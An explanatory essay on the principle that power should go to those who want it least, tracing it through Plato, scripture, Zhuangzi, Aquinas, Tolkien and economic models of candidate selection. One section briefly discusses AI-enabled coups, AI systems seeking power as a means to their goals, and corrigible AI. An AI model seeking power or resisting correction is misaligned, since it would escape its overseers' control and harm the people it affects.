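# Giving power to those who want it least: the principle and its application to the control of AI

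## What does it mean to give power to those who want it least?

The inverse principle is the claim that the more someone wants power, the less of it they should get. It is at least as old as Plato, and most people know it today as the saying that any politician eager for the job has shown that they shouldn't have it. The principle is much less clear as a rule for choosing who governs than as a saying, because "power" and "wanting" each have several meanings and the rule changes with them.

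### Power and office

Political theorists use "power" in two main senses. "Power over" is a relation between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) uses the political scientist Robert Dahl's standard definition, under which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. "Power to" is a capacity to get things done, whether or not anyone else has to obey. Thomas Hobbes used this sense when he defined power as a person's present means of obtaining some future good. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), a technical paper on AI agents, expresses this idea mathematically, measuring people's power by their ability to bring about whatever conditions they might desire.

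Power over other people takes several forms. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) imagines that Alice wants Bob to hand over his employer's secrets. She can threaten to have his arm broken, which removes his option of staying silent unharmed. She can also show him evidence that disclosure would benefit society, which changes what he believes and wants. Actually breaking his arm would also be an exercise of power, because it would make his life worse. Lazar measures power by how large these effects are, how much of a person's life they reach, and how many people one holder can affect. By all three measures, commanding an army gives someone much more power than a seat on a parish council, so choosing the wrong person to command the army does far more harm.

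The inverse principle concerns power over other people. The philosopher Adam Bales in effect explains why in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, where he asks which kinds of power come at somebody else's expense. He points out that a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and the power to do more, while patients gain years of healthy life in which to do things of their own, so nobody needs to ration this kind of power. Illegitimate power over others is different, because whenever one person has it, someone else is subject to it. Power over others can also be legitimate. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who sets the training and picks the positions with the team's consent and for its good. The principle therefore assumes that somebody will be in command and that it matters who, not that all command is bad.

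An office is a position in an institution whose tasks and powers belong to the position and pass to the next holder. The sociologist Max Weber thought this separation between office and holder essential to the modern state. In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) observed that no official personally owns the money he pays out or the buildings and weapons he controls. This separation makes offices easy to assign by rule, but people can also hold power without an office. A rule about who may hold office would not have removed the power of the American party boss Weber described, who collected votes and money and told the speakers what to say while keeping silent in public himself.

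### Reasons for wanting power

According to Weber, people in politics seek power either for its own sake or as a means to other aims, which may be "ideal or egoistic". Suppose three people want to be health minister, each with a different one of these three motives. The first enjoys having others obey. The second wants the salary, the standing and the contacts. The third wants to rid the country of measles, and the minister controls the vaccination budget.

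For the principle, desire for power means wanting control over others for its own sake or for its private rewards. Someone who enjoys being obeyed has this desire, and so does someone who is after the salary. Someone who seeks power to get people vaccinated against measles wants a result that power would help to achieve, and ought to be just as happy if someone else took the job and did the vaccinating. A rough test is whether the person would still want the post if the result were certain without them. Someone who wants high office mainly to avoid taking orders would fail this test, because independence is one of the private rewards of the position.

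People's motives are usually mixed and don't fit this division neatly. Weber explained the pursuit of power for its own sake as enjoyment of the feeling of prestige that power gives, which already sounds like a reward. He also distinguished living "for" politics from living "off" it, that is, making it a permanent source of income, but added that most people do both. Even someone who sincerely serves a cause gains a sense that life has meaning. The party boss Weber described had no political principles and sought power both for money and for its own sake. The measles campaigner may well come to like the ministerial car. Anyone applying the principle has to weigh these mixed motives or find a way to avoid weighing them.

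### Three versions of the principle

Taken literally, "inverse" is a piece of arithmetic. Give each person a score *d* for how much they want power, and make their share proportional to 1/*d*:

share of person *i* = (1/*d*ᵢ) ÷ (1/*d*₁ + 1/*d*₂ + … + 1/*d*ₙ)

If Ann, Ben and Cara have scores of 1, 2 and 4, the inverses are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to 1.75. Dividing each inverse by this total gives Ann 57% of the power, Ben 29% and Cara 14%.

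What it would mean to have 57% of the power is unclear. The three could divide a seven-year term, with Ann serving four years, Ben two and Cara one. They could enter a lottery with those odds. But if the shares are votes in a committee that decides by simple majority, Ann wins every vote and the other two have no power. The political theorist Iris Marion Young objected to treating power as something people hold in larger or smaller amounts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she saw power as a relation that exists in action, and thought that a table of holdings leaves out the institutions that produce it. The committee is a small example of this. Shares make more sense where power works like money. The essay *Three Notions of “Power”* describes a setting in which many agents trade and each has a single budget of bargaining power, which could be divided 57, 29 and 14.

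A worse difficulty is that the scores have no agreed scale. The shares depend heavily on how one writes the numbers down:

| Change to the scores | Scores | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 4 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| Double them all | 2, 4, 8 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| Add ten to each | 11, 12, 14 | 37% | 34% | 29% |
| Square them all | 1, 4, 16 | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Quarter Cara's alone | 1, 2, 1 | 40% | 20% | 40% |

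Doubling every score is harmless, like changing from metres to centimetres. Adding ten to every score, or squaring them all, keeps everyone in the same order but still shifts a great deal of power between them. Quartering only Cara's score treats her "4" as meaning what Ann means by "1", and nearly triples Cara's share.

The formula therefore needs an interpersonal ratio scale, on which it is meaningful to say that one person has twice as much of something as another. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, regards this as the strongest kind of scale on which anyone could plausibly measure welfare, and desire is hardly easier to measure. Many economists have doubted that such comparisons between minds mean anything. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, cites Lionel Robbins and Kenneth Arrow for that view but defends a milder one. List argues that evidence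 alone never settles how one person's satisfaction compares with another's, but that people can still make the comparison if they agree to treat some observable sign as a measure of it. For desire, the sign might be money or time spent on getting the post. But a million dollars is little to one candidate and a life's savings to another, so the choice of sign would do much to determine who gets what.

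If Ann's score falls from 1 to 0.01, her share rises above 99%. If it falls to zero, meaning she is wholly indifferent to power, the formula requires dividing by zero, and the natural reading is that she receives everything. If two people score zero, the formula doesn't determine how they should divide power between them. Someone who dreads power would presumably score below zero, which produces negative shares. Using 1/(1 + *d*) instead would give an indifferent person a large share rather than everything, but the size of the added constant is arbitrary and the outcome depends on it. A score of zero also doesn't show whether a person is indifferent to power because they are modest or because they don't care what happens to anyone.

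An exclusion rule avoids all this by disqualifying anyone who applied, campaigned or asked for the position, so nobody has to measure desire. The rule is cruder than the principle, which objects to wanting control or its rewards, and it excludes the measles campaigner along with the other two would-be ministers. It also misses people who badly want the post but wait to be invited. Somebody must still choose among the remaining people, and may have to press the chosen person to accept.

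The neutral version of the principle ignores desire and fills positions by lottery, a method called sortition that has a long history in government. A person who craves office has the same chance as one who never thinks about it, so sortition doesn't favor those who want power least, but it does remove the advantage that craving normally brings. If one eligible citizen in twenty craves power, then on average one in twenty of those drawn will too, whereas a contest open only to people who put themselves forward may attract a far higher proportion. The draw has to cover everyone eligible, because a lottery among volunteers selects only from people who seek the position. The drawback of sortition is that it excludes the good reasons for choosing someone along with the bad ones.

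The versions require very different amounts of knowledge. Proportional shares require measuring everyone's desire for power in common units with a true zero. Picking the person who wants power least requires only a ranking. An exclusion rule requires a record of who came forward, and a lottery requires only a list of names. This is probably why institutions have made some use of exclusion rules and lotteries but, so far as anyone has shown, none of proportional shares.

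### How it differs from neighbouring principles

The inverse principle concerns what people are like before they hold power. People often confuse it with the claim that power corrupts, which concerns what office does to them. That claim got its famous wording in an April 1887 letter from Lord Acton to Mandell Creighton, a fellow historian who Acton thought had been too gentle with the medieval popes: "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely" (*Acton-Creighton Correspondence*). If corruption by office were the only problem, choosing reluctant people would only delay it a little, and short terms would do more good. Acton thought character was a problem too, and went on to say that great men are almost always bad men, even when they have influence without authority, and that authority makes them worse.

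Another related view is that power should be limited, whoever holds it. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on AI and liberty, attributes the survival of the United States to its system of government, not to saintly or brilliant presidents. On this view, looking for a trustworthy ruler is a distraction. A reluctant dictator satisfies the inverse principle but not the principle of limits, while an ambitious president constrained by courts and elections satisfies only the principle of limits. *Resilience via fragmented power* applies the principle of limits to AI, arguing that even an AI system with bad goals is not a major problem if it has little power.

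A third idea, equal sharing, would give Ann, Ben and Cara a third of the power each, however much they wanted it. The literal formula gives the same result only when all the scores are equal. Equal sharing rests on an objection to hierarchy itself. Lazar argues that when A has power over B, their relation is unequal even if A treats B well, and that good ends alone don't answer this objection, because the power must also be used through proper procedures and by someone with the authority to use it. The inverse principle keeps the hierarchy and changes who is at the top, so the objection applies to reluctant rulers too.

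### Why the question arises for AI

AI raises the question about people and about machines. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and whoever controlled such a system might gain power over everyone else. *The value of moral diversity* describes the extreme case, a coup in which a small group in AI companies, governments or both uses the technology to entrench itself permanently. *Keep The Future Human* allows that some developers are altruists but holds that money, power or both drive many of them. The systems could also hold power themselves. Lazar thinks an AI system very likely has power over people if it can substantially affect them, could act otherwise, and is not under anyone else's effective control. Bales argues that a system built to pursue a goal has a reason to seek more power, because money, resources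 and control help with almost any goal, but doubts that AI systems will seek them without limit. Motives therefore can't be sorted as they are for human candidates, because wanting power only for the sake of a result, which is innocent in the would-be health minister, is what causes the worry in a machine. One response is to build corrigible AI, which accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. If engineers could make a very capable system that accepted being switched off, it would look like the reluctant ruler the principle recommends, and some people would be tempted to put it in charge.

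## Where does the idea come from?

Writers in ancient Greece, Israel and China distrusted people who were eager to rule, as did early Muslims and medieval churchmen. They agreed much less on why. The reason matters because it determines who counts as eager and what to do about it.

### Plato's argument

The fullest ancient argument comes from Plato, in *The Republic*, a dialogue of about 378 BC whose main speaker is Plato's teacher Socrates. In the first book Socrates argues with Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric who thinks that rulers make the rules for their own benefit. Socrates replies that ruling is a skill, and that skills serve other people. A doctor's skill heals the patient, and the doctor gets nothing from it except the fee. The argument then runs like this:

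1. A ruler who practises the skill properly does what is best for the subjects.
2. Ruling is therefore unrewarding in itself, and nobody will take on other people's troubles without wages.
3. The wages can be money, honour or a penalty for refusing.
4. Good people won't rule for money or honour, because they think it shameful to love either.
5. Only the penalty can move them, and the worst penalty is having to live under someone worse than themselves.
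6. Good people therefore take office as a necessity, when they can find nobody better or equally good to do it.

Socrates adds that in a city of only good people, the citizens would compete to avoid office as hard as people now compete to win it.

If this is right, eagerness is suspicious, because an eager person must be after the money or the honour. But the second step assumes that nobody wants to help others for its own sake. Socrates more or less admits this when he says that anyone who understood ruling would rather receive benefits than take the trouble to provide them. The would-be health minister who wants to rid the country of measles is a counterexample to that assumption.

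The fifth step has a different weakness, because vain people also believe everyone else would be worse. The philosopher Edvard Lorkovic, in Crisis Magazine's *On Willing and Unwilling Leaders*, recalls candidates for university leadership posts who gave this reason for wanting to be in charge. Lorkovic thinks these candidates missed the point, since most people are a little arrogant and judge their own merits badly.

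In the seventh book of the *Republic*, Plato gives a further argument, about peace. Socrates compares most people to prisoners in a cave who see only shadows, and philosophers to prisoners who have climbed out into the light. The philosophers would like to stay outside, but the founders of the ideal city must make them come back down and govern. Glaucon, Plato's brother, objects that this gives them a worse life than they could have had. Socrates answers that the law aims at the happiness of the whole city, and that these philosophers, unlike those in other cities who taught themselves, owe the city for their education.

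Socrates then states the principle that a city is governed best and most peacefully when its rulers are the most reluctant to rule, and worst when they are the most eager. People with nothing good in their own lives expect office to supply it. They fight over it like "rival lovers", and the fighting ruins both them and the city. His remedy is to give future rulers a life they like better than ruling, and he thinks only the life of philosophy is good enough.

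Plato therefore had to show that philosophy is the better life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic* explains that Socrates divides people into lovers of wisdom, of honour and of money, each of whom ranks their own pleasure highest. He then lets the philosopher decide which pleasure is best, partly because the philosopher knows more about the pleasures of money than the money-lover knows about those of learning. An ambitious politician would be unlikely to accept the philosopher as judge.

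The founders of Plato's city choose and train rulers for wisdom, not reluctance. The rulers' reluctance comes from what they have learned to enjoy. Plato gives no reason to trust someone merely for being reluctant to rule, and Lorkovic points out that an incompetent buffoon may also lack ambition, which doesn't make the buffoon any more competent.

### Do philosophers lose by ruling?

Socrates tells Glaucon that it is just to make philosophers govern, but he doesn't directly answer the complaint that it makes their lives worse. This is awkward because the main thesis of the *Republic* is that acting justly always makes a person better off. Philosophers are an exception to that thesis if they must give up the best life to act justly.

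*As Happy As Can Be* (Woods, 2010) reports that most scholars accept that the philosophers lose something by ruling. John Cooper writes that outside circumstances keep the city from giving them the best life they are capable of. Richard Kraut says they willingly sacrifice their own interest, which is philosophy, for others. Scholars then usually point to something that makes up for the loss. Cooper thinks philosophers care most about rational order, and that governing a city is a large part of pursuing it. Other scholars think philosophers care most about having a just soul, which they couldn't have if they refused to repay the city for educating them.

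Woods argues that philosophers lose nothing by ruling, not even time for philosophy. They need food and protection, which the farmers, craftsmen and soldiers provide in return for good government. If philosophers don't rule, worse people will, and philosophy does badly under such people. Socrates imagines a city that lets its potters feast all day and work only when they feel like it. Such a city would fall apart and the feast would end, and Woods thinks the same would happen if philosophers only contemplated. They could do that only on the Isles of the Blessed, the part of the underworld for exceptional people, where nobody needs feeding or governing.

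The comparison with the potters works best as an argument against all the philosophers giving up ruling at the same time. It is less clear why one of them couldn't stay at home while the others governed. Woods considers four kinds of philosopher who avoid ruling, including the independently wealthy and the deceitful, and concludes that none of them does more philosophy than those who rule.

If Cooper and Kraut are right, reluctant rulers make a real sacrifice, and a city that depends on them must keep finding people willing to make it. If Woods is right, philosophers who understood their situation would see that ruling serves their own interest. They would then govern partly to get security and leisure, which sounds like the private reward the inverse principle objects to. But they would presumably be happy to let someone equally good govern instead, so they wouldn't want control itself.

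### Having something better to do

The Hebrew Bible expresses a similar idea in a fable about trees. In The Posen Library's *Jotham's Fable*, a passage from the Book of Judges, the people of Shechem have made Abimelech king after seventy of his half-brothers were killed. Jotham, a surviving brother, shouts the fable at them from a mountaintop. The trees want a king and ask the olive, which refuses to stop making oil just to "wave above the trees". The fig won't give up its fruit, and the vine won't give up its wine. Finally the trees ask the thornbush, which accepts. It invites them to shelter in its shade and threatens to burn the cedars of Lebanon if the trees aren't acting honourably.

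The olive would have to give up a great deal to rule and the thornbush nothing, so the worst candidate is the one most likely to say yes. But the thornbush never asked for the crown, so a rule against asking wouldn't have kept it out. The commentator Matthew Henry, whose notes appear on Bible Gateway, praised the good trees for choosing to serve rather than rule. He took the fable as a compliment to Gideon, Jotham's father, and to similarly modest leaders. Plato would probably have thought less of the trees' refusal, because it leaves the olive, the fig and the vine under the thornbush, the penalty that should have persuaded them to accept.

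Chinese stories about refusing a throne give a different account of what the better thing is. Many of them are in the *Zhuangzi*, a book named after a philosopher of the fourth century BC. In *The Complete Works of Chuang Tzu*, which uses an older spelling of the name, the legendary emperor Yao offers the empire to a recluse called Xu You, saying that if he kept ruling himself, it would be like burning torches after sunrise. In The Anarchist Library's *Zhuangzi*, Xu You replies that a bird nesting in a deep forest uses only one branch, and a mole drinking from a river takes only a bellyful.

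A later chapter, Chinese Text Project's *Kings who have wished to resign the Throne*, collects more than half a dozen such refusals. One man tells Yao that he has no time to govern until he has dealt with an illness. The narrator remarks that only someone who does not care to rule "is fit to be entrusted with it". The chapter's reason is that life is worth more than a kingdom. When the marquis of Han is unhappy about some disputed land, an adviser asks whether he would seize the whole kingdom if it cost him a hand. The marquis says no. The adviser replies that he therefore values his arms above the kingdom, and that the disputed land is worth far less than either.

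This explains why a wise person might refuse power, but not why such a person would govern well. The story of Dan-fu comes closest to explaining that. When northern tribes want his territory, he leaves because he can't bear to have his people killed over it. His people follow him, and he founds a new state. Someone who won't sacrifice lives to keep a throne may well be a safer ruler than someone who will.

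The case of Prince Sou is weaker. The people of Yue have killed three rulers in a row, so the prince hides in a cave, but they smoke him out and put him in the royal carriage. The narrator says that the prince didn't mind ruling, only the danger that came with it, and that the people wanted him for this reason. But they could learn little about how he would treat them from his sensible fear of assassination.

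A. C. Graham's edition of Chuang Tzu places this chapter in a "Yangist miscellany", so it may not represent Zhuangzi's own views. The Yangists followed Yang Zhu, a thinker known for putting the care of one's own life before worldly gain. But three of the chapter's heroes drown themselves after someone offers them a throne.

### Asking as a disqualification

Other writers paid more attention to whether people ask for office than to whether they privately want it. In *Politics*, Aristotle criticised Sparta for making candidates for its council of elders canvass for election. He thought the city should appoint the worthiest man "whether he chooses or not". Unlike Plato, he gave no credit for reluctance, so the worthiest man should get the post even if he wants it.

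Aristotle objects to making men ask for a seat on Sparta's council of elders. Only ambitious men will ask, he argues, so the council loses worthy men who won't put themselves forward. He thinks the Spartan lawgiver made this rule to encourage ambition, and that this was a mistake, because ambition and greed lead to more crime than almost any other passion. He also reports that many elders took bribes, but he uses this to argue that someone should hold them to account, and doesn't blame the canvassing for it.

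Thomas More went further than Aristotle, who would have stopped requiring people to ask for office. In *Utopia* (1516), More's account of an imaginary island, the people elect their officials, but anyone who canvasses for an office loses all hope of holding any. More barely explains the rule, though he mentions nearby that the officials are neither haughty nor frightening.

Muhammad applied a similar rule to real appointments, according to a hadith (a report of something he said or did). In *Sahih Muslim 1733 c*, his companion Abu Musa recounts that two of his own cousins asked to govern some of the lands under Muhammad's authority. Muhammad replied that he gave such positions to nobody who asked for or coveted them. *Sahih al-Bukhari 7149*, from another of the collections that Sunni Muslims trust most, has nearly the same exchange. The rule also excludes people who want power but don't ask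 for it, though they are harder to identify.

Abu Amina Elias (2011), in *Hadith on Imamate*, quotes the thirteenth-century scholar al-Nawawi on why people who ask for a position of authority should not get it. Al-Nawawi says that God does not help a person who asked for the position, that nobody is up to the job without that help, and that unqualified people should not be appointed. He also says that asking casts suspicion on the person who asks. The suspicion is about what that person was already like, whereas the loss of God's help comes from the asking and would affect even someone who had been suitable beforehand.

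The prophet Joseph is the obvious difficulty for the Islamic rule, because in the Quran he asks the king of Egypt to put him in charge of the storehouses and recommends himself as a knowing guardian. Quran.is' *Surah Yusuf (Joseph) (Ayah 55)* treats this as an exception with conditions. A person may seek an office if nobody else would do it well, if he honestly judges that he can, and if it won't lead him into sin. His aim must also be to serve people, not to gain recognition, power or wealth. Joseph knew that a famine was coming and that nobody else in the government would treat the people justly. According to the commentary, seeking office in such a case is a duty.

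This exception would cover the measles campaigner. It might also cover many other people, because it depends on how they judge their own abilities and on a motive that, as the commentary acknowledges, lies in the heart and is known to God. The commentary applies the same reasoning to several early claimants to the leadership of the Muslim community, including Ali, Muawiya and Husayn, and says that each sincerely thought he would do the job best. Their disputes led to civil war. Plato expected such fighting from rival lovers of power, but on this account these men were not chiefly after power. The king of Egypt was more careful with Joseph and, according to the commentary, kept him as a guest for a year before giving him the post.

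Christians had to account for St Paul's remark that anyone who desires to be a bishop desires a good work. Gregory the Great, who became pope in 590, had tried to avoid the job by hiding. He wrote a handbook on pastoral care to explain why, hoping that people without such burdens would not rashly seek them and that those who had sought them would tremble at having succeeded. In a chapter reproduced in The Cathedral Close's *Cupidity Draw Back Your Bow* (2017), he complains that ambitious men use Paul's words to excuse their greed. He answers that Paul wrote when the leader of a congregation was the first to face torture and death, so nobody would have wanted the post except for the sake of the work. Seeking a job is good evidence of a person's motives when the job is dangerous, but not when it is comfortable.

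By Gregory's time a bishopric could be comfortable, and people had been buying them. The emperor Leo had responded to this buying with a law in the fifth century. Under this law, a bishop should be so free of ambition that others had to force him to accept the office, and a man who was willing to take it was unworthy of it. The phrase *nolo episcopari*, Latin for "I do not want to be a bishop", came to stand for this attitude, and later for refusals that nobody believed.

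In *The Summa Theologica*, written in the thirteenth century, Aquinas tried to say exactly which desires for a bishop's office are wrong. He calls it greed or ambition to want the rewards, such as honour and income, and presumptuous to want the rank above other people. Wanting to do good to others is praiseworthy, but because the bishop's work comes with the rank, Aquinas thinks it presumptuous to seek even the work unless the need is urgent. People may still wish to be worthy of the office, or to do its work well if they came to hold it. Aquinas adds that a bishop must already be good enough to improve others, so volunteering amounts to vouching for one's own virtue.

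Aquinas also thought it wrong to refuse office absolutely when a superior insists, because this puts one's own peace above other people's needs. One of the arguments he had to answer cited a holy man called Mark, who was said to have cut off his thumb to disqualify himself from the priesthood. Aquinas followed Augustine, who said that a person should study the truth if nobody imposes the burden of office, and carry the burden if somebody does. A man who waited for orders would satisfy Aquinas but not Leo's law, which required him to resist the orders too.

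### Modern versions

*Nolo episcopari* reappears in a letter that the novelist J. R. R. Tolkien sent to his son Christopher on 29 November 1943. In *From a letter to Christopher Tolkien*, Tolkien (1943) calls bossing other people the most improper job anyone can have. He says hardly anybody is fit for it, and "least of all those who seek the opportunity". He was leaning towards anarchy, by which he meant the abolition of control, or else towards a monarchy without a constitution. He also worried that the people then deciding what everyone needed would stay in charge permanently if they could, according to a summary of a passage missing from earlier editions in Tolkien Collector's Guide's *TCG Letter #86 / Carpenter Letter #52*.

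Tolkien's ideal king is mainly interested in "stamps, railways, or race-horses" and can sack his chief minister if he dislikes the man's trousers. Such a king inherits the job without seeking it, and his hobby, like philosophy for Plato's rulers, gives him something he would rather do than rule. Tolkien thought this arrangement had a fatal weakness, because it works only while the rest of the world is just as inefficient. The Greeks had defeated Xerxes, the invading king of Persia, but chemists and engineers had since given men like Xerxes so much power that decent people seemed to have no chance. Dan-fu could walk away from his invaders and start again elsewhere, but Tolkien thought that by 1943 there was nowhere left to go.

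Tolkien also doubted that reluctant people would stay reluctant once they held enough power. In *The Lord of the Rings*, Frodo sets out to destroy a ring of enormous power but in the end can't give it up. Tolkien (1963) says in *Letter to Eileen Elgar, September 1963* that nobody could have resisted the ring at that moment.

Douglas Adams made the idea into a joke in *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), and most people who quote it today use some version of his. The narrator says that the people who most want to rule are the least suited to it, and concludes that nobody capable of becoming President should be allowed to do the job. The conclusion is stronger than the premise, because it also rules out people who could become President but don't want to. The real ruler of Adams's universe is a man living in a shack who isn't sure that anything outside it exists. He has no desire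 for power, but he also doesn't worry about the people his answers affect, since he has no proof that they exist.

Arthur C. Clarke took the idea more seriously in two novels. In *Imperial Earth* (1975), a computer fills the top political posts at random from among the people qualified to hold them. One character says the ideal president would have to be forced into the White House and would then work hard in the hope of being released early. In *The Songs of Distant Earth* (1986), the people of another planet disqualify anyone who aims at the presidency and pick the president by lottery. More's rule excludes people who ask for office but lets voters choose among everyone else, while Clarke's lottery removes that choice. The lottery suits a planet where most people would do the job about equally well. Elsewhere it needs a list of qualified people, as in *Imperial Earth*, and whoever draws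 up the list has a good deal of power.

### Three reasons for distrusting seekers

The most common reason in these texts for distrusting people who seek power is that they have bad motives. Aristotle, Gregory and Aquinas all give this reason, as does Plato in the first book of the *Republic*. On this view, seeking power is only evidence of a person's motives, and better evidence can outweigh it. Gregory could therefore excuse people who had sought to become bishops when bishops were likely to be killed.

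In Jotham's fable and the seventh book of Plato's *Republic*, the case against people who seek power is that they have nothing as good to go back to. They need not be greedy or cruel. A city can respond without judging anyone's character, by making private life better or office less attractive. But the argument gives odd results as a way of choosing between people, because it counts against a kind person with few other prospects and in favour of a brilliant violinist with no idea how to govern.

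The remaining reason is that seeking office makes people worse. Al-Nawawi gives a religious version, and Aristotle gives a practical one in discussing Carthage, where people could buy the highest offices. He says that people who have paid for a position get into the habit of paying themselves back. Modern candidates can take on other obligations, such as promises to supporters. If this is the real problem, good motives don't protect people, and the measles campaigner who spends years trying to become minister is at risk too.

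The reasons lead to opposite conclusions about a person who has wanted office all their life but never tried to get it. If the danger lies in bad motives, this person may be the worst choice of all, because a rule against asking for office won't exclude them. But they are as safe as anyone if the danger lies in the seeking.

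## Why might wanting power make someone less fit to hold it?

Economists speak of adverse selection when the people who come forward are worse, on average, than those who stay away. Insurers worry about it because people who expect to fall ill are the most eager to buy health insurance. Politics could suffer from it in three ways: people who would exploit power value it more, able people have better alternatives, and contests for power reward effort and ruthlessness. These mechanisms can work separately, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

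### What power is worth to different people

In Econlib's *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter from a 1985 book, the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan compare political office to a monopoly sold at auction. Suppose a town sells the right to be its only baker. One bidder would charge a fair price, and another would charge as much as hungry people can pay. The second bidder expects a larger profit, so can offer more for the right. Brennan and Buchanan expect political office to go likewise to the people who value power most. They accept that many people are public-spirited, but doubt that public spirit is strong enough to make them fight for office against rivals who enjoy power over others.

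Someone who wants office only to achieve a result, such as vaccinating children against measles, gains from winning only if they would do better than whoever would otherwise hold it. If a rival would vaccinate nearly as many children, they have little reason to spend a year campaigning. Someone who enjoys being obeyed must win to get that enjoyment, however good the rival is. Public-spirited people should therefore fight hard against bad rivals, as Plato expected, and hardly at all against good ones. The danger is that each of them stays at home because they expect another decent person to run.

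Brennan and Buchanan distrust more people than the inverse principle would exclude, including people with moral projects, because those who most want discretionary power over others tend to want outcomes that most others wouldn't choose. A zealot who would close every bar for the drinkers' own good would compete hard for office. The inverse principle wouldn't exclude the zealot, who wants a result rather than control for its own sake. Brennan and Buchanan follow David Hume's advice to design a constitution as if everyone in government were a knave, rather than recommend looking for reluctant rulers.

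### What able people would give up

Plato's remark about the least eager rulers stands at the head of a paper by two economists, Caselli and Morelli (2004), in *Bad politicians*, who built a formal model of who runs for office. In the model every citizen compares private life with politics. Let π be the value of holding office, including pay, status and satisfaction. Let λ be what an able citizen earns in private life, φ the cost of campaigning and *P* the chance of winning. An able citizen runs only if

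*P*(π − λ) ≥ φ

Running is worthwhile for an able citizen only if the extra reward from office, multiplied by the chance of winning, at least covers the cost of the campaign. A less able citizen has a private income lower than λ, so the extra reward is larger. Whenever running is worthwhile for an able person, it is therefore also worthwhile for a less able person with the same chance of winning, but the converse doesn't hold.

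Suppose holding office is worth $110,000 a year in all and a campaign costs $15,000. A good engineer who earns $100,000 would gain $10,000 by winning, and wouldn't run even if victory were certain. A bad engineer who earns $50,000 would gain $60,000, and would run with a one-in-four chance of winning. The bad engineer has less to give up, like the thornbush in Jotham's fable, but doesn't love power any more than the good one does.

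Voters in the model prefer able politicians, but they can't elect people who don't run, so bad politicians can win even when every voter knows exactly how good each candidate is. Caselli and Morelli apply the same reasoning to honesty. A dishonest person may earn as much as anyone in private life but can expect to steal in office, so office is worth more to them than to an honest person, as in the baker's auction.

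Bad politicians also keep good ones away. They lower the prestige of politics and make it harder for competent colleagues to get anything done. Two countries with identical citizens can therefore end up with very different politicians, depending on whether politics is respectable enough for good people to run. Sitting politicians also help decide the pay, debts and civil service their successors will inherit. Weak politicians may prefer to keep the rewards of office low to avoid attracting stronger rivals.

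Some evidence suggests that such calculations matter. In 1990 the US Congress voted for a pay rise that greatly increased the pensions of members who stayed until the end of 1992. Caselli and Morelli cite an estimate that a significant number of members put off retiring to qualify. They also describe how, when a congressional seat in New York fell vacant in 1984, one credible candidate after another decided not to run, in some cases partly because of the pay. This left the seat open to an extremist whom any of them would probably have beaten. The pension case shows that money affects who stays in politics, but it doesn't show that the people who stayed were worse, and the New York seat is a single anecdote. Caselli and Morelli acknowledge that a proper test would be hard because nobody has a good measure of the psychological rewards of office.

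The model also requires that people who earn more would tend to govern better. This is doubtful for professions such as nursing and teaching, where pay may have little to do with judgment or character.

Caselli and Morelli sympathize with Plato's remark, but he would have disliked their conclusion that higher rewards can draw able people into office. Plato wanted rulers to have something better to do than rule, but the able people in the model don't run when they do. If the value of office rises to $140,000, the good engineer gains $40,000 by winning and will run if the chance of winning is at least 37.5%. An exclusion rule is useful in this model only while office is poorly rewarded, because once the rewards are high enough to attract able people, the rule disqualifies them too.

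### What it takes to win

People who want power still have to compete for it. Economists often represent such a struggle as a Tullock contest, which works like a raffle in which contestants buy as many tickets as they like, each ticket standing for a unit of effort. Each contestant's chance of winning is their share of all the tickets. In *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation*, Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden (2026) calculated how many tickets each contestant will buy when everyone responds sensibly to everyone else. They were studying how a coordinator can steer subordinates, but the calculation applies to any contest of this kind. With two contestants, the odds between them equal the ratio of their values of *v*/*c*, where *v* is how much each values the prize and *c* is what each pays per ticket.

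Suppose that the scores for Ann, Ben and Cara's desire for power (1, 2 and 4) measure how much each values the prize, and that effort is equally burdensome for all three. Ann doesn't compete, because the other two try so hard that her chance of winning wouldn't justify the effort. Ben wins a third of the time and Cara two thirds. The contest therefore reverses the order that the literal inverse formula gave them.

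How burdensome a candidate finds the effort matters as much as how much they want the prize. If each unit of effort is a quarter as burdensome for Ben as for Cara, he becomes the favorite by two to one, although she wants the prize twice as much. Money and free time both make effort less burdensome. So does a lack of scruples, because a candidate who doesn't mind lying is spared the discomfort that each lie would cause someone who hates it.

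Fehrler, Fischbacher and Schneider (2020), in *Honesty and Self-Selection into Cheap Talk*, tested in a laboratory whether such contests favor dishonest people. Participants playing politicians competed in pairs for a party's nomination by staking points in a Tullock contest, where staking more raises the chance of winning. The two parties' nominees then promised voters a share of a budget, and the winner of the election decided how much to hand over. A winner who was comfortable breaking a promise could keep more, and so had more reason to stake a lot on the nomination. Every politician stated in advance what they would hand over if elected, so the study could compare the winners with people who never got the nomination.

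*Who Runs?* (Fehrler, Fischbacher and Schneider, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, gives the details. The budget was 270 points. When voters couldn't see the stakes, politicians transferred about 0.6 points less to voters for each extra point they staked. Nomination winners would have transferred about 10 points less than losers, or 9% of the average transfer. Choosing between each pair by coin toss would have recovered half of that gap. The gap was much the same in rounds where politicians didn't have to pay their stakes, so it didn't come from politicians trying to get their money back.

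In another version of the experiment, voters could see how much each politician had staked. They were less likely to elect those who had staked a lot, and the gap between winners and losers almost disappeared. Fehrler and colleagues caution in the later paper that not every difference between the two versions was statistically significant. If voters punish visible eagerness, candidates have a reason to hide it. The experimenters assigned the role of politician at random, so the results concern how hard people fight for a post, not who volunteers for one. Fehrler and colleagues also point out that people who care strongly about equality might have staked the most, to keep selfish rivals out. That would have reversed the result, but in this experiment the selfish motive was stronger.

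A 9% loss is modest. The economist Hayek (1944), in *Why the Worst Get on Top*, described a much more severe form of selection. He argued that a totalitarian system would bring ruthless people to the top whoever founded it. He was responding to the comforting belief that fascist regimes were brutal only because thugs happened to found them, and that decent people could run the same system well.

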